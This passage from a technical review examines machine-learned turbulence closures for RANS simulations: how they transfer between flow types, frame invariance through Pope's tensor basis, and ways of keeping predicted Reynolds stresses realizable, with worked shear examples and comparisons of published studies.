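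Other closures trained on the same ducts did not transfer to the hills. Dehtyriov and colleagues trained a learned momentum force through the solver in the same way. It beat the baseline on ducts, but its average error on the hills was $48.7\times10^{-3}$. Field inversion followed by regression reached $74.5\times10^{-3}$. Training through the solver therefore does not explain the result by itself, and the form of the closure appears to matter a great deal. Better constants do not fully explain the gain either, since only part of it remained when Dehtyriov and colleagues fixed the coefficients at their average learned values.

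This result shows transfer from one type of flow to another, so "inherently limited" is too strong a claim about all learned RANS closures. It does not refute the claim for linear ones. The evidence covers only two types of flow, both on two-dimensional grids, and the duct-trained closure had 1.7 times the baseline's error on the steepest hill. An impinging jet would be a good next test, because the assumption that turbulence adapts quickly fails under strong streamline curvature and rapid acceleration.

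Spalart raised a limitation that would also affect nonlinear closures. In all common closures that use only local averages, including full Reynolds-stress transport models, near-wall turbulence obeys a generalised law of the wall, which extends the reasoning that works for the mean velocity. Real turbulence does not generally obey this law because its stresses also depend on the flow further from the wall. Spalart warned that a learned correction might still match the data by changing the model in ways that have no general validity. According to Rumsey and Coleman, most of the symposium's RANS panel had little hope of a breakthrough within the conventional framework.

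The participants disagreed about whether generality should be the goal. Spalart wanted one general-purpose model, because industrial flows combine many features in a single computation, and said that machine learning had not yet produced one. Others replied that many engineers already use different models for different classes of flow and want the most accurate one for their application. A closure that fails on jets may be adequate for a company that simulates thousands of similar ribbed channels. Mandler and Weigand's cooling channel shows the weakness of this position, because one component can contain several classes of flow.

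Ji, Duan and Du (2026) make the broadest claim of transfer in *Enhancing generalizability of machine learning general effective-viscosity turbulence model*. They judge closures on a four-level scale from earlier work. Level 1 requires a closure to work on shapes similar to the training shapes, and level 2 requires it also to do no harm on a flat plate. Level 3 requires success on the same kind of separation in a completely different geometry and at a different Reynolds number, and level 4 requires success on different kinds of separation. By their account, most learned stress relations fail even level 2, while two methods that correct a model's transport equations had already reached level 3. Ji, Duan and Du trained their own model on only two periodic hills, with $\alpha=0.8$ and 1.2, and claim that it reaches level 4.

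Their main idea is a change of scale. Like the tensor-basis network, their closure writes the anisotropy as a sum of tensors built from strain and rotation,

$$b=\sum_i g_iT_i,\qquad g_i=\frac{b:T_i}{\lVert T_i\rVert^2},$$

where the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and $\lVert T_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Where strain and rotation are weak, $\lVert T_i\rVert$ approaches zero and the target $g_i$ can become enormous. Ji and colleagues divide each tensor by its size and learn the coefficient of the result:

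$$\hat T_i=\frac{T_i}{\lVert T_i\rVert},\qquad \hat g_i=b:\hat T_i=\lVert T_i\rVert\,g_i.$$

For example, if $\lVert T_i\rVert=0.01$ and $\hat g_i=0.1$, the old target is 10 and the new one is 0.1. A physically possible $b$ has a limited size, so the new target $\hat g_i$ never exceeds about 0.82 in magnitude anywhere.

Ji and colleagues used a search program to find short algebraic formulas for the first four coefficients. Their model improved on its baseline for hills with $\alpha=0.5$, 1.0 and 1.5, and kept the law of the wall on a flat plate apart from a slight bump near it. It also predicted the pressure near an airfoil's leading edge better than the baseline at angles of 10° and 15°. In Rotor 37, a NASA compressor rotor with shock waves that turns at about 17,200 revolutions per minute, the model covered the whole operating range, while the baseline worked only near the maximum flow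 rate. The journal version adds a turbine cascade as a test case.

The most informative comparison is with the same method without normalisation, which also improved predictions for the hills but badly distorted the law of the wall. Good results on hills are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a flat plate. Part of the lost calibration seems to come from badly scaled targets, which can be fixed. Ji and colleagues also report that normalisation cut the training losses from as much as $2.58\times10^7$ to below 0.2, but the targets are on different scales, so the drop does not show a better fit.

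The claim of level 4 needs more support. The baseline is a k–epsilon model from the 1970s, which is easier to beat on separated flows than SST. *A few-shot and physically restorable symbolic regression turbulence model* (2026) uses the same normalised tensors and includes a comparison with SST, in which its three-term version did worse than SST on every periodic hill. Ji and colleagues also rejected the formula with the lowest training loss because it performed too poorly, then checked formulas with higher losses until one met their criteria. If they judged performance on the validation flows, those flows no longer count as unseen.

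The fit is also flawed because Ji and colleagues compute each coefficient separately, although the tensors overlap. In a plane flow, $\hat T_3$ and $\hat T_4$ are exact opposites, so the sum counts the same part of $b$ twice. This double counting does no harm in the plane training flows, where that part acts like a pressure, but it may not be harmless in a three-dimensional compressor flow.

Another problem is that three of the five inputs in the final formulas contain the mean velocity itself, one of them through the ratio of turbulent to mean kinetic energy. The mean velocity depends on the frame of reference. For example, air that moves slowly past the casing of a compressor moves fast relative to the spinning blades. The formulas can therefore predict different stresses for the same turbulence, depending on whether the flow is computed in the frame of the casing or of the blades.

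## Making a closure independent of the observer's frame

The formulas of Ji and colleagues can give different stresses for the same turbulence because they contain the mean velocity, which depends on the observer's motion. Turbulence does not change when an engineer describes it from a moving car, turns the coordinate axes or switches from metres to feet. A closure should therefore predict the same stress each time, with the components converted to the new axes and units. An ordinary neural network does not have this property, so researchers usually build it into the form of the closure.

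### Changes of observer that should have no effect

Galilean invariance means that the laws of motion are the same for all observers who move at constant velocity relative to one another. The turbulence behind a wing is therefore the same whether the wing is fixed in a wind tunnel with air flowing past at 50 m/s or flies through still air at that speed. But a network that takes the mean velocity as an input receives 50 m/s outside the wake in the tunnel and 0 in flight, so it may predict different stresses. Using velocity gradients as inputs instead avoids this problem, because adding a constant to the velocity doesn't change them.

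The orientation of the axes matters too. Let $Q$ be a matrix that turns or mirrors the axes, so that $Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I$. The velocity gradient $G$ then becomes $QGQ^{\mathsf T}$, and a closure $b=h(G)$ has to satisfy

$$h(QGQ^{\mathsf T})=Q\,h(G)\,Q^{\mathsf T}.$$

Suppose a network receives the separate components of $G$ and trains only on channels that run along the $x$ axis. The rule "$b_{12}$ is proportional to $G_{12}$" may fit those data well. If the same channel runs along the $y$ axis instead, the only nonzero component is $G_{21}$, and the rule predicts no shear stress.

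Dimensional consistency requires a closure to give the same answer in any system of units. Since $b$ has no units, it can depend only on dimensionless inputs. The velocity-gradient tensors $S$ and $\Omega$ become dimensionless when multiplied by $k/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the dissipation rate of $k$. In the SST model, $k/\varepsilon=1/(\beta^*\omega)$. From here on, $S$ and $\Omega$ stand for the dimensionless tensors. Shih and Lumley (1993) showed that dimensional analysis and the theory of invariants together lead to general forms for turbulence closures.

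A closure that meets these requirements can be reused with different axes and units. Buchanan and colleagues trained theirs on a hill in the $x$–$y$ plane in dimensionless units, then applied it unchanged to the NASA hump, which they computed in the $x$–$z$ plane in physical units. They could not have done this with a network that took raw components as inputs.

Papers differ on what "Galilean invariance" covers. Ling, Jones and Templeton, in *Machine Learning Strategies for Systems with Invariance Properties*, include rotations and reflections. Kaandorp and Dwight (2018), in *Data-Driven Modelling of the Reynolds Stress Tensor using Random Forests with Invariance*, treat rotational invariance separately, and mark several of their inputs as invariant to rotation but not to the observer's motion. One of these is the ratio of turbulent to mean kinetic energy, which Ji and colleagues also use.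 Such inputs are safe only if everyone measures velocity relative to the same body.

### Why a steadily rotating frame is different

Turning the axes once only changes how the flow is described. A frame that keeps turning, such as one fixed to a compressor blade, adds a Coriolis force, and turbulence responds to it. Speziale (1988), in *Turbulence Modeling in Non-Inertial Frames of Reference*, derived what this implies for closures. In a frame with angular velocity $f$, the equation for the velocity fluctuation $u'$ gains one explicit term, $-2f\times u'$. The centrifugal force and any straight-line acceleration of the frame act only on the mean flow. A closure should therefore keep its form in a frame that accelerates in a straight line, and should depend on the frame's rotation only through the absolute rotation rate of the fluid,

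$$\Omega^{\mathrm{abs}}_{ij}=\Omega_{ij}+e_{mji}f_m,$$

where $e_{mji}$ is the permutation symbol and, for this formula, $\Omega_{ij}$ and $f_m$ are in physical units.

A closure should let the stress depend on the frame's rotation, because rotation can change the turbulence. In simulations that Speziale describes, rapid rotation disrupted the transfer of energy from large eddies to small ones and greatly reduced the dissipation. The standard k–epsilon model cannot predict these effects because its equations are the same in every frame. Speziale found one exception, which is that the Coriolis force acts like a pressure and has no effect on the fluctuations if they are two-dimensional. This exception does not cover ordinary planar flows, where only the mean flow is two-dimensional.

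A closure that uses $\Omega$ can use the absolute rotation rate instead. Pettersson Reif gives an algebraic model of this kind, with an adjustable constant multiplying the frame's rotation. None of the standard test flows rotates, so good results on them do not show whether a learned closure handles rotation correctly.

### Pope's tensor basis

Assume that $b$ depends only on $S$ and $\Omega$. The most general polynomial contains products of any length, such as $S\Omega S^2\Omega$. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every 3-by-3 matrix $A$ satisfies

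$$A^3=\operatorname{tr}(A)\,A^2-\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{tr}(A)^2-\operatorname{tr}(A^2)\right]A+\det(A)\,I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Cubes and higher powers therefore reduce to lower ones, and extended versions of the theorem do the same for long products of two matrices. In 1975 Stephen Pope kept the combinations that are symmetric and have zero trace, as $b$ does, and found that ten are enough:

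$$b=\sum_{n=1}^{10}g_n(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_5)\,T_n.$$

The tensors are

$$\begin{aligned}
T_1&=S, & T_2&=S\Omega-\Omega S,\\
T_3&=S^2-\tfrac13\operatorname{tr}(S^2)I, & T_4&=\Omega^2-\tfrac13\operatorname{tr}(\Omega^2)I,\\
T_5&=\Omega S^2-S^2\Omega, & T_6&=\Omega^2S+S\Omega^2-\tfrac23\operatorname{tr}(S\Omega^2)I,\\
T_7&=\Omega S\Omega^2-\Omega^2S\Omega, & T_8&=S\Omega S^2-S^2\Omega S,\\
T_9&=\Omega^2S^2+S^2\Omega^2-\tfrac23\operatorname{tr}(S^2\Omega^2)I, & T_{10}&=\Omega S^2\Omega^2-\Omega^2S^2\Omega,
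\end{aligned}$$

and the five invariants are

$$\lambda_1=\operatorname{tr}(S^2),\quad \lambda_2=\operatorname{tr}(\Omega^2),\quad \lambda_3=\operatorname{tr}(S^3),\quad \lambda_4=\operatorname{tr}(\Omega^2S),\quad \lambda_5=\operatorname{tr}(\Omega^2S^2).$$

Rotating the axes by $Q$ changes $S\Omega$ to $QSQ^{\mathsf T}Q\Omega Q^{\mathsf T}=QS\Omega Q^{\mathsf T}$, because $Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I$. The same cancellation happens in every product, so each $T_n$ rotates with the axes. The traces stay the same, and so do the values of $g_n$, which depend only on them. This holds for any functions $g_n$ of the traces, including those computed by an untrained network.

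In planar mean flow the list is much shorter. For an incompressible fluid, $S^2$ and $\Omega^2$ are then both multiples of $\operatorname{diag}(1,1,0)$, which gives

$$T_3=\tfrac12\lambda_1 D,\qquad T_4=\tfrac12\lambda_2 D,\qquad D=\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,-\tfrac23\right),$$

with $\lambda_3=\lambda_4=0$ and $\lambda_5=\tfrac12\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The remaining tensors reduce to multiples of $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ or vanish, so three tensors and two invariants are enough. The opposite signs of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ explain the overlap between $T_3$ and $T_4$ in the model of Ji and colleagues. A regression that includes both cannot tell their coefficients apart.

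Even $g_3$ cannot be determined if a closure learns only from velocities in planar flows. In these flows, $T_3$ acts only like a pressure, which is why *Physical interpretation of neural network-based nonlinear eddy viscosity models* (2023) drops it. $T_3$ also adds nothing to the production of $k$.

The ten tensors are partly redundant in three dimensions as well. A symmetric tensor with zero trace has five independent components, so at most five of the $T_n$ can be linearly independent at any point. *Self-scaling tensor basis neural network for Reynolds stress modeling of wall-bounded turbulence* (2026) uses only the first five. The full set is still useful because any fixed choice of five tensors can become linearly dependent at some points, where their coefficients may have to be very large.

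The coefficients do not have to come from data. Gatski and Speziale (1992), in *On Explicit Algebraic Stress Models for Complex Turbulent Flows*, derived them from modeled stress equations by assuming that the anisotropy has reached equilibrium. In planar flow their result is

$$b^*=-\frac{3}{3-2\lambda_1^*-6\lambda_2^*}\left[T_1^*+T_2^*-2T_3^*\right],$$

where the stars mark quantities rescaled by the model's constants. At large strain the denominator can reach zero, so they modified the formula to keep it finite. The closure of Dehtyriov and colleagues, which transferred from ducts to hills, learns the coefficients of a model of this family.

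### A worked example: simple shear

Let the fluid move along $x$ with a velocity that increases with $y$ at a constant rate $\gamma$, and let $s=\gamma k/\varepsilon$. Then

$$S=\frac s2\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Omega=\frac s2\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\-1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
T_2=\frac{s^2}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The linear term $g_1S$ gives only the shear component $b_{12}=g_1s/2$ and leaves the normal stresses equal. In real shear flows, the fluctuations along the stream are stronger than those across it. The term $g_2T_2$ supplies this difference:

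$$b_{11}-b_{22}=-g_2s^2.$$

In the logarithmic layer of the SST model, $g_1=-0.09$ and $s=1/\sqrt{0.09}\approx3.33$, so $b_{12}=-0.15$. If the reference data gave an illustrative normal-stress difference of 0.3, $g_2$ would need to be about −0.027. With only these two terms and $g_2$ held constant at that value, $b_{22}$ would fall below its physical limit of −1/3 once $s$ exceeded about 5. An invariant closure can therefore still predict physically impossible stresses.

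Now turn the axes by 90 degrees, so that the new $x$ axis points along the old $y$ axis and the new $y$ axis against the old $x$ axis. $S$ changes sign and $\Omega$ does not, so $T_2$ becomes $(s^2/2)\operatorname{diag}(1,-1,0)$. The invariants are still $\lambda_1=s^2/2$ and $\lambda_2=-s^2/2$, so $g_1$ and $g_2$ keep their values. The stream now runs along the second axis, and the difference between the streamwise and cross-stream components is

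$$b'_{22}-b'_{11}=-g_2s^2,$$

as before. The shear component becomes $b'_{12}=-g_1s/2$. Its sign should change, because one of the two new axes points against an old one.

The same terms produce the vortices in a square duct. If the flow initially runs straight along $x$, the tensors $T_2$ and $T_3$ give

$$b_{yy}-b_{zz}=\left(\tfrac12g_2+\tfrac14g_3\right)\left(G_{xy}^2-G_{xz}^2\right),$$

where $G$ is also dimensionless. The two normal stresses now differ wherever the two gradients do.

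### The tensor basis neural network

Ling, Templeton and Kurzawski (2016), in *Reynolds Averaged Turbulence Modeling using Deep Neural Networks with Embedded Invariance*, put Pope's formula inside a neural network. At each point the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take $k$, $\varepsilon$ and the velocity gradient from a RANS solution, and form the dimensionless $S$ and $\Omega$.
2. Compute the five invariants and the ten tensors.
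3. Feed only the invariants into the network, which has eight hidden layers of 30 nodes and returns ten numbers, $g_1$ to $g_{10}$.
4. Multiply each tensor by its coefficient and add the results to get $b$.
5. During training, compare $b$ with the DNS or LES value and adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error.

The training set had six flows, including a duct, a channel, two jets in crossflow and a square cylinder. The test flows were a duct at a lower Reynolds number and a wavy wall, a geometry that was not in the training set. The baseline for comparison was an ordinary network trained on the nine separate components of $S$ and $\Omega$. The table gives the root mean squared error in $b$.

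| Model | Duct | Wavy wall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear eddy-viscosity model | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Quadratic eddy-viscosity model | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary network | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Tensor basis neural network | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The tensor basis network's advantage over the ordinary network is large in the duct and slight at the wavy wall. This advantage may not all come from invariance. The tensor basis network had several times as many weights, and its basis supplied products such as $S\Omega$ that the ordinary network had to learn. The ordinary network was also trained without rotated copies of the data.

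Ling and colleagues then put the predicted anisotropy into a flow solver. The solver produced corner vortices in the duct, but they were too strong, and false vortices appeared near the center. At the wavy wall, it predicted a smaller separated region than the DNS did. Both eddy-viscosity models missed the separation.

Kaandorp and Dwight replaced the network with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree divides the training points into groups with similar inputs and fits ten constant coefficients to each group. Because the tensors are redundant, this fit may not have a unique solution when a group is small, so they added a small penalty on large coefficients. They took the median over 100 trees, then smoothed the result in space because a forest's output jumps between groups and the solver needs its derivatives.

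### Rotated data and symbolic formulas

Another approach is to train the network on the raw components of many rotated copies of the data. Ling, Jones and Templeton tested this on the flow around a wall-mounted cube, with 10,000 training points. Their target was a scalar that measures the strength of the anisotropy, which is easier to learn than a full tensor.

Combining ten rotations about each of three axes gave 1,000 copies of the data. A network trained on these copies had an error only 5% higher than one trained on invariants, but training took 1,176 processor-hours instead of 7. Adding mirror images doubled the data, and the error was then 14% higher than with invariants. Random forests never learned three-dimensional invariance from the copies, perhaps because the depth of the trees was capped. When only rotations in a plane mattered, ten copies were enough, and the network did better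 than the one trained on invariants. The paper's explanation is that the invariants impose more symmetry than a planar problem needs.

Even after this training, the invariance is only approximate. Miller, Kommalapati and colleagues (2025), in *Structure tensor Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes turbulence models with equivariant neural networks*, point out that no data set can contain every rotation, so invariance is not guaranteed at angles between those in the data. For a closure based on $S$ and $\Omega$ alone, there seems little reason to train on rotated copies when the exact basis is known.

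A closure's outputs, like its inputs, should not depend on the observer's frame. Some closures predict the rotation between the axes of the RANS stress and those of the true stress. *Representation of Reynolds Stress Perturbations with Application in Machine-Learning-Assisted Turbulence Modeling* (2017) describes this rotation with Euler angles, whose values depend on the choice of coordinate axes. With these angles, predictions were potentially unreliable even when the training and test flows differed only in Reynolds number. Unit quaternions, which also describe rotations, worked better. Their components still change sign when the frame is mirrored, so *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach for Augmenting Turbulence Models* (2018) adds mirrored training data.

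Symbolic methods use the tensor basis but replace the network with a short formula. Schmelzer and colleagues, for example, start from a library of candidate terms and keep the few that explain most of the data. A result might look like

$$b^\Delta=(c_1+c_2\lambda_1)\,T_1+c_3T_2,$$

which is exactly invariant for any constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. An engineer can read such a formula, see how it behaves at large strain and code it in a few lines. Buchanan and colleagues list the drawbacks: very different formulas can fit the same data about equally well, complex ones may overfit, and a small change in a formula can cause a large change in stress. Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, try a compromise. Their network computes the $g_n$ by combining learned curves of one variable each, which a reader can plot and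 sometimes replace with a simple expression.

A tensor basis becomes unwieldy as a closure takes more input tensors, because the number of terms grows exponentially. Miller and colleagues avoid deriving a basis by using equivariant networks, in which each layer's output tensors rotate with its inputs. For the rapid part of the pressure-strain correlation, one term in the stress equations, their errors were orders of magnitude below those of existing models. They tested on idealised homogeneous turbulence and have yet to show the same gain in a complete RANS model.

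### What invariance leaves unsolved

Invariance keeps a model's predictions from depending on the observer's frame, but the model still cannot distinguish points that have the same inputs and different stresses. In the cube test, the best model that used invariants had a mean error of about 32% of the average target, even though the validation points came from the same flow as the training points. Ling, Jones and Templeton attribute this error to influences from elsewhere in the flow, which local values of $S$ and $\Omega$ cannot capture.

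For example, the mean velocity peaks at the center of a plane channel, so $S$ and $\Omega$ are both zero there and every $T_n$ vanishes. With finite coefficients, the closure must then predict equal fluctuations in all directions. Real turbulence at the center is anisotropic, partly because eddies arrive from the sheared regions on either side.

Pope's assumption was not intended for such cases. According to *A Divide-and-Conquer Machine Learning Approach for Modelling Turbulent Flows* (2024), the assumption requires a high Reynolds number, a location far from walls and negligible transport of Reynolds stress by the flow. The last condition fails just behind a hill crest, for example.

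Inputs beyond the five invariants can improve predictions. In a straight duct without vortices, all five depend only on the magnitude of the shear. Kaandorp and Dwight found that they could not describe the duct's anisotropy accurately and added the gradient of $k$, which also indicates where a point lies relative to its surroundings. *Data-driven approach for modeling Reynolds stress tensor with invariance preservation* (2023) reports that this input improved predictions of both anisotropy and velocity. The input helps less in planar flows. *Deep Structured Neural Networks for Turbulence Closure Modelling* (2022) shows that many of the 47 invariants in one extended set are always zero in such flows.

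A gradient still describes only the immediate neighborhood. To include upstream history, a closure needs either transport equations that carry information along with the flow or inputs from a wider region. *Non-local, frame-independent data-driven turbulence modeling by using deep neural networks* proposes a network that uses inputs from a wider region. Miller and colleagues also caution that the Reynolds stress itself may not fully describe the turbulence. It measures how strong the fluctuations are in each direction but not whether the eddies are long or short in that direction, and two flows with the same Reynolds stress but differently shaped eddies can respond differently to the same strain.

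## Keeping predicted stresses physically possible

In the simple-shear example, an invariant closure eventually predicted a $b_{22}$ below −1/3, which would require a negative mean square velocity. The realizability condition rules out such predictions. Neither Pope's tensor basis nor the standard eddy-viscosity models enforce it.

### Where the bounds come from

Choose any direction and describe it by a unit vector $n$. The velocity fluctuation along it is $n_iu_i'$, and its mean square cannot be negative:

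$$\overline{(n_iu_i')^2}=n_i\tau_{ij}n_j\ge 0.$$

Every Reynolds stress has three perpendicular principal axes, along which its shear components vanish. The mean square fluctuations along these axes are the eigenvalues $\phi_i$ of $\tau$. None is negative and they add up to $2k$, so each lies between 0 and $2k$. The anisotropy tensor has the same axes, and its eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\phi_i}{2k}-\frac13,\qquad -\frac13\le\lambda_i\le\frac23.$$

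From here on, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\lambda_3$ denote these eigenvalues, not Pope's invariants. They sum to zero, so $\lambda_1$ can exceed 2/3 only if $\lambda_3$ is below −1/3. It is therefore enough to check that $\lambda_3\ge -1/3$.

The bounds also limit the components of $b$. The diagonal components must lie between −1/3 and 2/3 and the off-diagonal components between −1/2 and 1/2, but a tensor can satisfy these limits and still be physically impossible. For example, if $b_{12}=-0.4$ and the other independent components are zero, the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the last is below the minimum of −1/3.

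### The barycentric triangle

Three numbers that add up to zero contain only two free values, so each set of eigenvalues corresponds to a point in a plane. Banerjee and colleagues proposed a convenient way to draw it in 2007. They define three weights,

$$C_1=\lambda_1-\lambda_2,\qquad C_2=2(\lambda_2-\lambda_3),\qquad C_3=3\lambda_3+1,$$

which always add up to 1, and place the point at the weighted average of the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents a limiting state of turbulence.

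| Corner | Eigenvalues of $b$ | Fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| One-component | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | along a single line |
| Two-component | 1/6, 1/6, −1/3 | equally strong in all directions within a plane, none across it |
| Three-component (isotropic) | 0, 0, 0 | equally strong in all directions |

Sorting the eigenvalues guarantees that $C_1$ and $C_2$ are not negative. Only $C_3$ can be negative, so an impossible stress always lies beyond the edge between the one- and two-component corners. Real turbulence approaches this edge near a wall, because the wall suppresses fluctuations perpendicular to it.

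### Standard models can break the rule

In simple shear with dimensionless shear rate $s$, the linear model with the usual coefficient of 0.09 gives $b_{12}=-0.045s$ and no other anisotropy. The eigenvalues are $0.045s$, 0 and $-0.045s$. In the logarithmic layer, where $s\approx3.33$, they are 0.15, 0 and −0.15, well inside the triangle. The smallest one reaches −1/3 at

$$s=\frac{1/3}{0.045}\approx7.4,$$

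and beyond that the model is unphysical. At $s=10$, it predicts a mean square fluctuation of $-0.23k$ along one of the diagonals between the $x$ and $y$ axes.

Adding the nonlinear term makes matters worse. With $g_2=-0.027$, the smallest eigenvalue reaches −1/3 at $s\approx4.4$, even before $b_{22}$ does.

For a linear model, a cap on the eddy viscosity is enough. If $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the strain rate in physical units, the stress is realizable whenever

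$$\nu_t\le\frac{k}{3\sigma}.$$

Menter's cap in the SST model has a similar effect inside boundary layers, where it limits the eigenvalues in simple shear to ±0.155. The cap weakens with distance from the wall, so SST does not guarantee physically possible stresses throughout the flow. *Realizability-Informed Machine Learning for Turbulence Anisotropy Mappings*, by McConkey and colleagues, lists SST with the k–epsilon and k–omega models as popular closures that can violate the bounds. They infer from this popularity that realizability is not a hard requirement for a new model.

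### Penalties during training

The least intrusive remedy is to add a term to the training error that grows when a prediction leaves the triangle. Eidi and colleagues use

$$R(b)=\left\langle\max\!\left(0,\lambda_1-\tfrac23\right)^2+\max\!\left(0,-\tfrac13-\lambda_3\right)^2\right\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean an average over the training points, and multiply it by a chosen weight. A penalty leaves the form of the closure unchanged, so its output stays as smooth as before and costs nothing extra in the solver. But it acts only at training points where the current prediction is impossible. DNS stresses are all realizable, so a closure that fits them well triggers the penalty rarely, and nothing restrains it at new inputs.

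Riccius, Agrawal and Koutsourelakis (2023), in *Physics-Informed Tensor Basis Neural Network for Turbulence Closure Modeling*, trained an early closure of this kind. Its anisotropy error was about 70% below that of a k–omega model, but they had also given the network more inputs, so the gain is weak evidence of the penalty's effect. McConkey et al. and Eidi et al. each trained their network both with and without a penalty. The last column below gives the change in root mean square stress error, calculated from their figures.

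| Study and test flow | Penalty weight | Impossible points without penalty | Impossible points with penalty | Change in stress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McConkey and colleagues, flat plate | 100 | 0.6% | 0% | +45% |
| McConkey and colleagues, square duct | 100 | 9.2% | 0.4% | +9% |
| McConkey and colleagues, periodic hill | 100 | 1.7% | 0.3% | +27% |
| Eidi and colleagues, periodic hill | 10 | 0.09% | 0.58% | −0.4% |
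| Eidi and colleagues, new geometries | 10 | 4.35% | 5.08% | +2% |

McConkey and colleagues removed most of the violations, but the predicted stress became less accurate. They measured this error in $2kb$, the quantity that enters the momentum equation, and report that the error in $b$ itself fell. In the ablation by Eidi and colleagues, the penalty brought no benefit, and violations became slightly more common both on a type of hill seen in training and on two geometries absent from training, a converging–diverging channel and a curved step.

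Eidi and colleagues explain that the penalty targets the size of violations rather than their number, and that there were few to begin with. They give no spread for these percentages, so part of the increase may be chance. The balance between the fit and the penalty in the training error probably matters too. Their network predicts its own variance, and the training error divides each squared error by twice that variance. With a typical predicted standard deviation of 0.04, this multiplies squared errors by about 300, while the penalty multiplies squared violations by only 10. McConkey and colleagues gave the penalty 100 times the weight of the fit.

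A strong penalty therefore seems to work for familiar types of flow. All three of McConkey's test cases were of that kind, so they do not show that the penalty would help on a new geometry, where Eidi and colleagues found far more violations.

### Projection and rejection

Projection corrects the stress after the closure predicts it. It computes the eigenvalues and axes of $b$, moves the point defined by the eigenvalues to the nearest edge of the triangle if it lies outside, and rebuilds the tensor with the new eigenvalues and the old axes. Riccius and colleagues describe how Ling and colleagues did this with their original tensor basis network.

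At $s=10$, the linear model predicts eigenvalues of 0.45, 0 and −0.45. Projection changes them to about 0.304, 0.029 and −0.333. This changes the shear component from −0.45 to about −0.32, which reduces the production of turbulent energy by 29%. Projected stresses are always realizable, even for inputs unlike any in the training data.

A drawback of projection is that the slope of the projected stress changes abruptly where the raw prediction crosses the edge of the physically possible region, although the stress itself is continuous. Since the momentum equation contains the derivative of the stress, the force on the fluid can jump between neighboring cells. Projection also discards information, because a slightly impossible prediction and a wildly impossible one can end up at the same point on the edge. If the predictions are random samples that represent uncertainty, they pile up on the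 edge, as *Quantifying and Reducing Model-Form Uncertainties in Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Simulations* (2015) found.

*A realizable and scale-consistent data-driven non-linear eddy viscosity modeling framework* (Mandler and Weigand, 2022) combines limits on the learned coefficients with a correction based on the triangle to make the solver more stable. Mandler and Weigand's later hill-trained closure always limits the coefficients but applies the realizability correction only if the solver needs it. The limits alone don't guarantee physical stresses, because they allow an eddy viscosity up to about 2.2 times the standard value, at which simple shear becomes unphysical at $s\approx3.3$ instead of 7.4.

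A search program that produces thousands of candidate formulas can reject the unphysical ones. *Realizability-Constrained Machine Learning for Turbulence Closures in Wake Flows*, by Ansari, Mehta and Akolekar, does this while the solver is running. The program drops a candidate after 1,000 iterations if the solver's residuals, which measure how far the equations are from balance, are too large. After 2,000 iterations, it drops candidates whose residuals have stopped falling and those with an impossible stress at any checked point in the wake. The stress check allows a small tolerance because the solution has not yet converged.

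Without any filter, 58.4% of the 6,528 candidates gave impossible stresses at the end of the run. Filtering on residuals alone reduced this to 33.1%, and adding the realizability check reduced it to 1.7%. Computing time fell by 42%. The best unfiltered formula fitted the training velocities about 5% better than the best filtered one, but its pressure residual stalled at about $10^{-3}$, compared with $10^{-6}$ for the filtered formula. The residual checks alone achieved nearly the same convergence, so they account for most of that improvement.

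The surviving formulas also had smaller coefficients on $T_2$. Among the five best models of each kind, the average fell from 10.1 to 0.45. Ansari and colleagues report that their models stayed realizable on a rectangular cylinder, an airfoil and a submarine-like body. This is encouraging, but passing at the checked points of one cylinder wake doesn't guarantee that a formula will stay realizable elsewhere.

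### Outputs that cannot leave the triangle

A closure can also have an output form for which every possible value is realizable. One option is to let the network predict the entries of a triangular matrix $L$, known as a Cholesky factor, and set

$$\frac{\tau}{2k}=\frac{LL^{\mathsf T}}{\operatorname{tr}(LL^{\mathsf T})}.$$

For any direction $n$, the product $n^{\mathsf T}LL^{\mathsf T}n$ equals the squared length of $L^{\mathsf T}n$, so it cannot be negative. The output varies smoothly with the entries of $L$ unless they are all zero.

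The entries of $L$ depend on the choice of axes, however, so an ordinary network that predicts them loses the invariance that the tensor basis provides. Squaring a tensor-basis expansion would preserve both properties:

$$A=g_0I+\sum_n g_nT_n,\qquad \frac{\tau}{2k}=\frac{A^2}{\operatorname{tr}(A^2)}.$$

Because $A$ is symmetric, its square is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Both matrices rotate with the coordinate axes. However, the stress is no longer linear in the coefficients, which makes them harder to fit and interpret. The formula also has no separate eddy-viscosity term. Solvers are more stable when they treat such a term together with the unknown velocity, so one would have to separate it from the rest of the stress and add the remainder as a source term.

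Another option is to predict the position in the triangle directly. *Quantifying and Reducing Model-Form Uncertainties in Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Simulations* maps the triangle onto a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and a network can easily keep two outputs within that range. The closure still needs the principal axes. If it takes them from the RANS stress, they can turn abruptly where two RANS eigenvalues coincide, and the predicted stress can jump.

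There is little direct evidence that constrained outputs improve RANS predictions. Eidi and colleagues conclude that strictly guaranteeing physically possible stresses would require a constrained output, but leave it to future work. The closest test is on a different material. *A neural network architecture and training algorithm to predict viscoelastic stresses* (2026) uses a Cholesky output for the tensor that describes how polymer molecules stretch in a flowing liquid. This tensor must also have positive eigenvalues. The constraint worked as intended, but the simulation of a simple traveling wave remained stable without it. The paper reports that the problem is more severe in a chaotic flow, where violations are more likely. The main argument for constrained outputs in turbulence closures is therefore that they guarantee physically possible stresses.

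### A possible stress can still be wrong

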